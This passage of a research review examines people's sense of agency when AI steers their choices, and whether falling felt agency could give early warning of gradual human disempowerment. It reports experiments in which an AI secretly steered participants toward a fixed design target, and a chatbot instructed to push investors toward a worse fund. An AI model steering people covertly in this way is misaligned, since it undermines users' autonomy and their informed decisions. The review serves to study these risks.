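For the three of diamonds, the magician's influence on the choice is about 16 percentage points (17.8% minus the 1.9% expected by chance). The spectator has complete control over the outcome, since someone who thought of the queen of spades could name it. In the Criss-Cross force, by contrast, the magician has no influence on where the spectator cuts, but the cut does not affect which card they get.

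The first group of spectators were therefore right to feel in control of the outcome, but wrong if they also believed that nobody had guided them. An AI assistant that steers a decision and then carries it out faithfully puts its user in the same position. Checking whether the user's choice made a difference would not reveal the steering, so researchers also have to find out what the user would have chosen without the assistant.

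Toida says this account would be weakened if people's sense of having authored a choice fell in proportion to how strongly a technique biased that choice, whatever the technique. Felt authorship would then depend only on the strength of the influence, and there would be no separate link to explain. An experimenter could test this by using several forces of different strengths and asking participants after each one whether the choice had come from them. The nearest evidence Toida cites from outside magic is a virtual supermarket study in which making healthy products more eye-catching changed what people chose without clearly changing how they experienced the decision, though the study did not measure the sense of agency.

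### AI that steers a choice

Toida also describes an experiment by Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied steering and driving, that built forcing into a conversation with an AI. Participants designed a virtual environment with the help of an AI that secretly worked towards a fixed target. The AI narrowed the options with questions and reframed the participants' answers, but the participants still reported a relatively high level of agency.

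How far an AI can move a decision is easier to measure when one option is clearly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. With a fixed amount x going in each period, the final value is proportional to

(x − order fee) × (1 − management fee)

In an invented example, one fund charges 1 per order and 4% for management, and another charges 3 per order and 1%. Someone investing 100 per period keeps 95.04 in the first fund and 96.03 in the second, before any growth. At that amount, the second fund is better however the market performs, so neither taste nor caution is a reason to prefer the first. The better fund is hard to spot because the ranking reverses for someone investing 50 per period.

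Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote one of the funds. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points lower when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The effects were no smaller when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers working for commission also steered people towards the worse fund, but the bank's chatbot lowered the share choosing the better fund by 13.6 points more than they did.

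These figures describe what people chose but don't measure whether the choice felt like their own. The bank result still matters here, because one might expect people to protect their independence once they know an adviser has a motive. Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which telling people that a chatbot's recommendations were sponsored also did not significantly reduce its influence.

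### Changing one's mind on random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice contained no information. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

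| | In person (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since the robot agreed half the time and people almost always kept their answer when it did, their final answer matched the robot's in about 79% of trials in person and 83% online. If they had ignored the robot, the figure would have been 50%.

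Participants also rated their confidence, which is different from felt agency but shows how such influence can go unnoticed. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, even though its advice was random. When it disagreed, people who kept their answer lost 8 to 9 points, while those who switched to the robot's answer lost almost nothing in person and gained about 4 points online. The people who kept their answer had started out much more confident, and they remained more confident than those who switched.

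Changing one's answer was not necessarily foolish. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is 55% sure of their own answer, and believes that the robot is right 70% of the time, should conclude after a disagreement that they have only a 34% chance of being right:

(0.55 × 0.30) ÷ (0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70) = 0.34

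The participants believed that the robot's advice was informed, but it was random. They had the final say throughout, yet they deferred to the robot in most of the cases where it disagreed with them. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were students and members of the public, so the percentages are weak evidence of how trained officers would behave.

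### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem the person is still working on.

They tested for it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

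| | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI, when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those who could use it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and raised overall accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. But confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy.

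In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave had 450 people rate their confidence in each answer, because a single rating at the end can't show how people felt about the answers that the AI got wrong. People were correct 74.4% of the time when the AI was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, yet their confidence did not differ reliably between the two. They were still more often correct when they felt surer, but their confidence did not indicate whether the AI had misled them.

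"Surrender" is a strong word for this evidence. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people gave the AI's answer, which doesn't show whether they had checked it. The AI's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give unaided, so some of the 79.8% would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm the wrong answers did. People could also resist the AI when they had reason to. With a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers it gave when they consulted it, up from 20.0%.

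As with the drone mission, confidence is only an indirect guide to felt agency. A person can be certain of a sum that a calculator did without feeling that they worked it out, and someone who takes an AI's answer to a puzzle may be just as certain and just as aware that the answer came from the AI. The experiments with magicians measured how free and in control people felt, but the choices were trivial. Those with AI advisers involved more demanding decisions but mostly measured confidence. An experiment would combine the strengths of both if it randomly varied an AI's advice on a decision people cared about and then asked them whether the choice had come from them.

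### Delegating gladly

Low felt agency can also mislead, because people may feel little agency over decisions they still fully control. Suppose someone finds bills tedious and chooses to have an assistant pay them. Every month it sends a list of the payments due, and they can cancel any of them or go back to paying by hand. Asked how far they caused the electricity bill to be paid, they might answer 1 out of 7, even though they could still pay late or change supplier if they wanted to.

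Shaw and Nave say of their own concept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. A rating of 1 could equally come from a customer who chose to defer or from one whose bank had stopped accepting instructions any other way. The two customers differ in whether they chose the arrangement, whether they would find out if something went wrong, and whether they could still do the task themselves.

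People who delegate a task can lose the ability to take it back. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. A doctor might delegate willingly while still fully able to resume the work, and a few years later be unable to do it well. If the doctor felt little agency over the AI's findings at the start, their agency rating would have little room to fall, so it would be much the same before and after they lost the skill.

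### Reading a score

How much these errors matter depends on how common they are. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have lost real influence over their work to an AI system. Only 30 of them feel the loss, because the system shapes their choices before they make them. Of the other 900 employees, 180 feel little agency because they have gladly handed over tasks they could resume tomorrow.

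| | Low felt agency | High felt agency |
|---|---|---|
| Lost influence | 30 | 70 |
| Kept control | 180 | 720 |

Among the 210 employees with low scores, 14% have lost influence, compared with 9% of the 790 with high scores and 10% of the whole company. Learning an employee's score would therefore barely change a manager's estimate of whether that person had lost influence.

Follow-up questions could correct many false alarms. The company could ask people with low scores whether they wanted the arrangement and whether they could do the task themselves, and have a few of them try it. If this ruled out false alarms for 150 of the 180 willing delegators and excluded none of the 30 others, half of the remaining 60 low scores would be genuine.

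The 70 employees who have lost influence without feeling it are much harder to identify by asking them. They would say that they weighed the options and decided, as the spectators who named the three of diamonds did, and much of that would be true. To find them, the company would have to vary what the AI recommends, as Greubel's and Holbrook's teams did, and measure how much people's decisions change in response. Following good advice closely may be no cause for concern, so a more telling test is whether people still follow the advice when it is wrong and they have the means to tell.

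## How reliable the measures are outside the laboratory

Even if all of the company's employees answered sincerely, their scores could mislead a manager. Researchers developed most measures of agency for a single laboratory session, and the company would be using them in offices for years. That raises four separate questions:

- *Repeatability.* Does a person get a similar score on another day if nothing has changed?
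- *Real tasks.* Does a measure that works with key presses and tones also work with the software people use?
- *Groups.* Do people of different ages, languages or jobs get the same score if they feel equally in control?
- *Time.* Does a score of 5 this year mean the same as a score of 5 in ten years?

A measure can give repeatable results without measuring felt agency. For example, people would answer very consistently if asked whether they are left-handed, but their answers would have nothing to do with how much control they feel.

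### Why a strong effect can rank people poorly

Many laboratories have found binding, but the amount each person shows may not be stable over time. In *Temporal binding*, de Azevedo, Cravo and Buehner (2025) tested this with four tasks. Participants used the Libet clock, estimated intervals, reproduced intervals with a key, or tried to anticipate a flash. On average, they showed binding in every task except anticipating the flash. Their scores were consistent within a session, but much less so from one session to the next.

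de Azevedo, Buehner and Cravo (2023), in *A comparison of temporal binding across different tasks*, a conference poster on the same work, give the figures. In the first experiment, 57 people came for two sessions, and in the second, 46 people came for six. The poster reports repeatability as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

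intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

At 1, everyone would get the same score every time. At 0, last week's score would be no help in predicting this week's. The best result for single sessions was 0.54, for the clock task, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.70. When the team pooled sessions in threes, every task scored above 0.7. Averaging helps because errors in different sessions partly cancel out. If they are independent, the repeatability of an average of k sessions is

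k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the figure for one session. With r = 0.54 and three sessions, this gives 0.78.

It may seem odd that such a well-established effect ranks people so poorly. The reason is that differences between people make an average effect harder to detect but are exactly what a ranking needs. Experimenters usually test an average effect with

t = average effect ÷ (standard deviation of scores ÷ √number of people)

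Here are two invented tasks, each with 50 participants:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average binding | 60 ms | 20 ms |
| Standard deviation of people's lasting amounts of binding | 5 ms | 30 ms |
| Standard deviation of the error in one session | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| t | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A task can be excellent for showing that binding exists but poor for comparing people. If people have nearly the same amount of binding, most of the difference between two people's scores is noise. A company that wants to know which employees have lost agency would need a task that gives each person a repeatable score. In the poster's first experiment, the average effect was strongest for reproducing intervals and much weaker for the clock, yet the clock gave the most repeatable scores.

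The choice of task also affects who seems to have the strongest binding. Scores for estimating and reproducing intervals were correlated (0.53 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second), but scores for the other pairs of tasks were not. Someone with strong binding on the clock task could easily have weak binding when estimating intervals.

The Sense of Agency Scale did somewhat better over two months, in both its Hebrew and French versions.

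### Three months of daily measurements in Japan

The most thorough test of both kinds of measure in daily life is a phone study. Shirai, Sugisaki and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency*, followed 100 adults in Japan for about three months between November 2023 and April 2024. The app sent three surveys a day and asked participants to complete at least one. They earned 10,000 to 15,000 yen, depending on how many surveys they completed.

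Each survey included three positive items from the Sense of Agency Scale. Participants answered each on a slider from 1 to 15, for a total between 3 and 45. They then did a short version of the clock task. In one part the clock started by itself, and in the other they pressed a button to start it. In both parts they reported where the dot was when the clock changed colour. The binding score is the difference between their errors in the two parts.

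| | Ratings | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 32.5 points | 0.02 clock units |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Carry-over from one day to the next (1 = complete) | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Average change over 90 days | −0.7 points | −0.3 clock units |

Ratings and binding were unrelated. A difference of one clock unit in binding was associated with a difference of 0.01 points in the rating (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04).

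Shirai and colleagues suggest that implicit agency fluctuates from moment to moment, and recommend measuring it often. A simpler explanation, given the average score, is that the phone task didn't measure binding. Scores could run from −30 to 30, so the clock face presumably had 60 units, each lasting about 43 ms. That makes the average shift about 1 ms, whereas Ivanof's team found shifts of 60 to 65 ms in the perceived time of a tone, using a clock of the same speed. In the usual task the press produces the tone, but in the app it only started the clock, and the colour changed at some point as the dot went round, so people may not have felt that they caused the change. Shirai and colleagues also acknowledge that each session may have had too few trials.

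The published formula also makes the binding score negative when the colour change seems to come early, which would indicate more binding, but Shirai and colleagues interpret negative scores as a loss of agency. Either the formula or the interpretation must be reversed, so it is unclear whether the slight downward trend means less binding or more. Even if the score did measure binding, the averaging formula implies that a typical participant's score would need all 134 surveys to reach a repeatability of about 0.7.

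The ratings were far more stable, which makes them suitable for comparing people. But this stability doesn't show that the ratings would respond to a loss of control. Some people habitually drag sliders to the right, and this habit alone would make their scores high and repeatable.

The average fall in the ratings was tiny compared with the variation in a typical person's answers, which was about 4.5 points around their own average. Some of the trends are also less certain than the main analysis suggests. The fall among women was highly significant in that analysis (p < 0.001), which assumed that all women shared the same trend. When the researchers instead resampled whole participants, the 95% interval for women included no change. An increase among people in their fifties was more robust to resampling.

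The study had no comparison group, so the cause of these changes is hard to identify. Shirai and colleagues mention the season as one possibility, since the study ran from late autumn to spring. They also cite an earlier app study in which ratings rose between November and December, but its participants were working towards goals such as healthy eating.

### What went missing

The Japanese study had good participation for three months of daily surveys. Of the 100 people, 98 were still taking part in the second month and 90 after day 60. On average, they completed a survey on 80% of the days up to their last one, so people who stopped early don't lower this figure.

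The mean rating fell 1.6 points, from 33.1 in the first month to 31.5 after day 60. The main analysis, which largely compares people with themselves, implies a drop of only about 0.5 points over the same period. The rest of the drop probably reflects changes in who was still answering and how often.

Practice is another complication. Typical errors in reading the clock shrank from about 3 units in the first month to 2.5 after day 60, whether or not participants had started the clock themselves. Participants may have improved at the task, or the less careful ones may have dropped out of the study.

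Studies in daily life also have technical faults that researchers would notice in a laboratory. A third of the surveys are timestamped between midnight and 6 a.m., although the app was supposed to send them while people were awake, and only 3% are timestamped between 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. It would explain this pattern if the app recorded times in UTC, which is nine hours behind Japan. If so, the study's comparisons between times of day are mislabeled, but its main results are unaffected.

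### From the clock task to real software

A measure could be repeatable and still be a poor guide to how people experience the software they use. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) tested this with three ways of giving a computer a command: pressing a button, tapping a touchpad, and tapping a sensor on one's own forearm. In their first experiment, with 21 people, binding measured with the clock averaged 96 ms for the skin sensor, 54 ms for the button and 41 ms for the touchpad. Coyle's team had earlier found 109 ms for skin and 43 ms for a button with the same software, so the average result repeated well.

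In the second experiment, a separate group of 42 people used the three devices to shoot at UFOs in a simple game. They played for three minutes with each device and then answered three questions about control.

| | Skin compared with touchpad | Skin compared with button |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Higher for skin | Higher for skin |
| "It felt like I was in control of the movements" | Higher for skin | No significant difference |
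| Degree of control | Higher for skin | Higher for button |
| Feeling that the tap or press made the ship shoot | Higher for skin | No significant difference |

Players hit 96% of the targets with the button and 92% with each of the other devices. As in the steering game, they may have taken success as evidence of control. Players with higher hit rates reported somewhat more control (a correlation of 0.22 after allowing for reaction times).

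Bergström and colleagues conclude that the implicit sense of control influences the explicit one, but that differences in performance can hide this. A comparison of three devices is weak evidence for that conclusion. Binding predicted the ratings in only one of two comparisons, which is about what one would expect by chance. Because the two experiments had separate samples, they can't show whether the people with more binding also felt more in control. Players also found the skin sensor more captivating and stylish than the other devices, so its novelty may have raised their ratings.

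Bergström and colleagues needed two experiments because the clock task doesn't fit into ordinary computer use. It requires single, clear-cut actions such as clicks, which rules out typing and pointing. People also have to watch the clock throughout, so an office worker could do the task before or after writing a letter, but not during it. Each condition often takes more than 20 minutes. The first experiment took about 80 minutes, and the team excluded three of the 24 participants, who seemed to have confused the press with the beep.

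Judging intervals doesn't require the clock, and people can do it online. But Silver, Tatler and colleagues found in *Method matters* that the results depend heavily on how people give their answers. Participants either pressed a key or watched an on-screen hand press a button, then judged how long the outcome took to follow. Some typed an estimate, and others reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. As the true interval grew longer, typed estimates rose relative to it, while reproduced intervals fell relative to it. The binding effect, which is the difference in judgments between acting and watching, also depended on both the answer method and the length of the interval.

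Silver and colleagues advise caution about any binding effect obtained this way online. They analysed data from only 136 of their 210 participants, mostly because the others' answers suggested they hadn't engaged with the task. They also required participants to use a desktop or laptop computer. A study that let people use their own phones would add further differences in timing.

### Long studies and field studies are rare

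Two recent reviews show that little research has tracked people's sense of agency over technology in daily life. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of agency in *cognitive augmentation*, meaning wearable or similarly close technology that extends abilities such as memory, attention or decision-making. They screened 434 papers published between 2003 and 2023, read 108 of them in full, and found none that met their criteria. They then widened the criteria to include related technologies and kept 27.

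The closest match was a study in which participants tried a beanie in everyday settings. The beanie detects drowsiness and uses sound and electrical stimulation to help people fall asleep. Villa and colleagues count it as cognitive augmentation only in a broad sense. Another paper reported interviews with long-term users of a head-mounted device for people with low vision. The review probably missed some work because it covered only two computing and engineering databases. It also stops in 2023, when many people were just starting to use chatbots.

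Villa and colleagues propose measuring agency continuously by recording electrical activity in the brain, which would avoid interrupting people to question them. They reanalysed data from 27 people who played a risk-taking card game with and without what they believed was help from an AI, and found that activity in two frequency bands differed between the two conditions. However, believing they have help may also change people's attention and effort, so researchers would need to check that the signal changes with agency when these stay the same.

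Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people's autonomy and sense of agency when they interact with robots. They found 22 studies published between 2011 and early 2024. Only seven concerned the sense of agency. All seven were experiments in which people interacted with a robot, and five of them measured binding.

Most of the 22 studies were short and focused on a single task. Glawe and colleagues identify only two that gave any insight into longer-term effects, and both relied on interviews. In one, care staff reflected on the use of pet robots with people who have dementia. In the other, people discussed how they imagined living with a companion robot might affect them over time. Some of the research on autonomy comes from real workplaces, including a study of industrial robots and workers' freedom to decide how to do their jobs, but that freedom is closer to actual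 control than to the experience of it.

### Comparing groups

The company might also want to compare its drivers with its accountants, or its offices in two countries. A difference in their average scores could come from felt agency or from how they answer. A simple model of a questionnaire item separates these possibilities:

answer = starting point + sensitivity × felt agency + random error

Suppose two groups have the same felt agency, 4 on some underlying scale, and the item has a sensitivity of 1 in both. If the item's starting point is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, their average answers will be 5 and 6, and the second group will wrongly appear to feel more in control. Changes over time are still comparable, because a one-point fall in felt agency lowers both averages by one point. If the sensitivity in the second group were 0.5, the same fall would lower its average by half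 a point, and changes would not be comparable either.

In the survey before the Japanese study began, men made up 79% of the lowest-scoring quarter of participants but only 57% of the sample. These men may have felt less control, or they may have read the items more strictly. One item is "I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions", and a person's answer may depend as much on their ideas about duty as on their experience. As with standards that shift over time, a statistical check can't show which explanation is right if one group answers every item lower.

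Binding has a similar problem, because groups may differ in how well they can do the task. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* introduced a new task partly because earlier ones were unsuitable for comparing children with adults. In the Japanese study, the binding scores of people in their fifties varied nearly twice as much from one survey to the next as those of people under 40 (a variance of 12.2 against 6.7). A company that flagged everyone whose score fell by a fixed amount would therefore flag more of its older employees by chance.

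Studies of different groups are also hard to combine. Of the 22 studies of robots, only two used the same questionnaire, and half took place in Europe.

### How many people a survey would need

Suppose the company surveys the same employees twice, a few years apart, and wants to detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move an average employee from the 50th percentile of the first survey to about the 46th. The number of people it needs is approximately

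n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − r) ÷ 0.1²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The correlation between people's scores in the two surveys is r, and 2 × (1 − r) is how much individual changes vary, in squared standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 784

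If the correlation between people's scores in the two surveys is 0.2, the company needs to survey about 1,250 people twice, because individual scores vary more between surveys and make the average change harder to detect. If it surveyed different people each time, it would need about 1,570 in each survey.

These figures are for a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in the *scores*, which include noise. If people's underlying feeling fell by 0.1 of its own standard deviation, a noisy measure would register a smaller change. Suppose the only reason the two sets of scores differ, apart from the fall itself, is random error. The correlation between the surveys then equals the repeatability R, and

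n = 7.84 × 2 × (1 − R) ÷ (0.01 × R)

The company would need about 470 people if its measure were as repeatable as the Japanese ratings (0.77). If the measure were only as repeatable as the phone binding scores (0.02), the company would need about 77,000 people, or far more measurements from each person.

### Errors that a larger sample does not fix

A change in average ratings can have several causes:

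observed change = change in feeling + change in standards + effect of repeated testing + change in who answers + random error

A larger sample reduces only the random error. With enough people, the company could measure the sum of the other four very precisely without knowing how much each contributed.

Felt agency can change through *habituation*, as people get used to a technology. Someone with a new lane-keeping system may notice every tug on the steering wheel in the first week and hardly any a year later. Noticing the tugs seems to be what lowers drivers' felt agency, so it might recover even if the car still steers just as much. Drivers' ratings would then be accurate about the feeling but misleading as a measure of control. However, ratings can also recover because people have learned to use a system well and have more control. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test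 how much difference people's choices make, both when the system is new and after people are used to it.

People's answers can change because their standards change, even when the feeling stays the same, as with the office worker who came to regard being able to stop a letter as a lot of control. One check is to ask people in the second survey to rate again how much control they had at the time of the first. If they gave themselves a 6 then but would now call it an 8, their standards have probably relaxed. The check is imperfect because it relies on memory, and it doesn't work for people who weren't there at the time, such as employees who joined after the assistant arrived and have never written the letters alone. As these employees replace earlier staff, the average standard can shift even if no one's own standard changes.

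Repeated testing is easier to deal with. In each round, the company could include some employees who haven't taken the survey before and compare their answers with those of employees who have.

Dropout distorts survey results most when the people who leave are the ones who have lost agency. Suppose 1,000 employees all rate their control at 5 out of 7. An AI system then takes over the work of 200 of them, whose ratings fall to 3, so the true average falls to 4.6. If half of those 200 quit before the second survey and everyone else stays, the average among the remaining 900 is 4.78, and the survey detects only about 55% of the real fall. Surveying more people would not fix this, since the same pattern among 100,000 employees would hide the same share of the fall.

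Recruiting extra people to allow for dropout would keep the sample large but would not remove this error. Researchers often check for it by comparing the earlier scores of people who left with those of people who stayed. Here the two groups' earlier scores would not differ, because everyone began at 5. The company would have to survey the people who quit.

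## Whether falling felt agency could give early warning of gradual disempowerment

A company's staff survey covers only that company, while gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### How influence could drain away without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't run without people. A cup of coffee, for example, depends on farmers, drivers and baristas who work for wages and then spend them. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of US output for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and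 governments face similar pressure from rival states. These systems then depend less on people, even though nobody decided that they should.

Oil states are a partial precedent for gradual disempowerment, because governments that don't need taxes from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. Measures that protect people economically can also weaken them politically. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

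Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system:

| System | What ties it to people now | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and consumer spending | AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | Share of popular content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; AI's power to persuade |
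| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and voters | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; how far democratic processes still change outcomes |

None of these records how much control people feel they have.

### The case for asking people

Most of the proposed measures count what AI does. If AI makes a growing share of a firm's decisions, its managers may have lost influence, or they may have gained a useful tool. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these cases apart as an open research question. People inside the firm may know the answer before it shows up in any statistics. A loan officer knows whether anyone in the office still rejects the AI's recommendations, and what happens to those who do. Surveys of employees are also cheap, and they reach small employers that publish nothing about their use of AI.

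Felt agency may also help predict whether people will object to losing control, even if it is a poor measure of how much control they have. People who feel that they are losing control may strike, complain or vote for a change, but those who still feel in control as their influence declines have no reason to resist.

To work as a leading indicator, felt agency would have to fall before people lose control, fall because they are losing it, and add up from individuals to institutions. It would also have to leave time to act:

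usable warning = time until the loss is irreversible − time to detect the fall − time to respond

Suppose felt agency starts to fall by 0.02 standard deviations a year. A survey that questions about 800 people twice can reliably detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, which would take five years to occur. If a government then needs four years to pass and enforce a law, the survey helps only if the loss is still reversible nine years after felt agency began to fall.

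### Whether the feeling falls first

Falling felt agency would probably give early warning in some cases. In the flight simulator, ratings of felt agency fell as soon as the computer visibly chose the heading. Many workplaces will hand over decisions one at a time and just as visibly, and their staff may notice the loss long before the organisation can do without them.

But felt control can also hold until automation is nearly complete. With the joystick, ratings fell reliably only above 90% automation, and a warning that came at 95% would be very late. Office workers might notice sooner, because they have years to see what an AI system is doing, whereas people used the joystick for seconds at a time and couldn't inspect its software.

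Economic signals can be just as late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation in which AI takes over the remaining human tasks at a steady pace, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A worker with a growing salary and an increasingly capable assistant might feel more in control every year until the collapse, so rising felt agency would not be reassuring either.

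Cultural disempowerment may be the hardest kind to detect from felt agency. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but not a loss of cultural power, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. If AI gradually changes what people find beautiful or worth defending, their wants change too, and they may never feel that they have lost anything. Forcing and "cognitive surrender" are small-scale examples of influence that people fail to notice. The argument is plausible but too sweeping, since some people do notice, and complain, that recommendation algorithms have changed their habits. Still, it suggests that ratings of felt agency will give better warning of lost economic and political power than of changes in tastes and beliefs.

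### Whether lost control is the cause

People also feel less in control when they fall ill, when rents rise or when their party loses an election. News about AI could have the same effect on someone whose work hasn't changed at all. The usual way to separate these causes is to compare places:

effect of AI = change where AI arrived − change in similar places where it did not

If ratings of felt agency fall by 0.3 points in offices that adopt an AI system and by 0.2 in similar offices that don't, the system accounts for about 0.1 points. This comparison works as long as AI affects only the offices that adopt it. If AI weakens the bargaining position of everyone in an industry, staff in the other offices lose influence too, and subtracting their decline removes part of the effect the survey was meant to detect.

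Even if AI caused a fall in felt agency, the fall may be harmless, because people can delegate gladly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A survey would therefore also have to establish whether people could take a task back.

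### From individuals to institutions

The step from individuals to institutions is the weakest. Suppose a port's crane operators work their cranes by hand and feel fully in control of them. The port then builds an automated terminal that could handle all of its traffic if the operators walked out. Their daily work hasn't changed, so their ratings of control over it should stay the same. But a strike would no longer stop the port, and their influence over its owners depended largely on that threat.

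Measures of felt agency could also miss a loss of influence among voters. One vote among ten million almost never decides an election, so each voter has very little individual influence to lose. But voters could lose their collective influence if officials came to rely on AI systems for advice, drafting and enforcement, and the government no longer needed its citizens' taxes. Voters would still choose a candidate freely, mark the ballot themselves and often see their candidate win. Their felt decision, action and outcome agency could all stay high while elections had less and less effect on what the government did.

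*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. Humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, so researchers have no single decision-maker whose sense of control they could measure. Averaging everyone's ratings doesn't solve this, because it gives a person choosing a film the same weight as a minister choosing a budget. Weighting people by their influence over institutions would be better, but researchers would have to measure that influence first, and could then use that measurement directly.

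It is also unclear how local losses would combine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving their social mechanisms underdeveloped. Without an account of how delegation in thousands of offices changes what a government does, nobody can calculate how large a fall in average felt agency should cause alarm.

### What population surveys already ask

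Several long-running surveys ask about control. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries in waves several years apart, asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out. The American National Election Studies have asked since the 1950s whether respondents think people like them have any say in what the government does. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys about AI, about six in ten US adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with just under half of the AI experts surveyed. More than half of each group wanted more control.

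A crane operator could reasonably rate life as a whole highly and still say that people like them have no influence on government. Of these questions, the one about life as a whole comes closest to a general rating of felt agency, but it also covers family, health and friendships. If work makes up a quarter of what people think about when they answer, a one-point drop in control at work lowers the answer by only a quarter of a point.

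The question about government is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but Americans' answers to it became much more pessimistic between the early 1960s and the late 1970s, decades before modern AI. A new rise in pessimism would therefore not by itself point to AI. Pew's question mentions AI, but it asks about control over whether AI is used in people's lives. Someone whose bank and phone both rely on AI could have no control over that and still make all of their own important decisions.

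Surveys that are years apart may also be too slow, since a large shift to AI could happen entirely between two waves. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025, and later 75%.

### How many alarms would be true

Even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when the problem it detects is rare. Suppose researchers monitor 1,000 public agencies, 5% of which are losing control of their decisions to AI. An indicator with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 40 of those 50 agencies. If its specificity is also 80%, it would wrongly flag 190 of the other 950.

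| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control | 40 | 10 |
| Keeping control | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are true.

A sensitivity of 80% may be optimistic for felt agency. In the invented company where 100 employees had lost influence, only 30 felt it. If sensitivity were 30% and everything else stayed the same, the indicator would raise 15 true alarms and 190 false ones, so 7% of its alarms would be true.

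Repeating the survey adds false alarms. If each sound agency had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm every year, 89% would have at least one within ten years. In practice, the same agencies with pessimistic staff would probably trigger false alarms repeatedly, and officials would learn to ignore the alarms.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the 230 flagged agencies took another test with the same accuracy, it would confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and 38 of the 190 false ones, so 46% of the confirmed alarms would be true. A second questionnaire would help much less, because staff who are pessimistic on one are likely to be pessimistic on the other, so a test of what people do is a better candidate.

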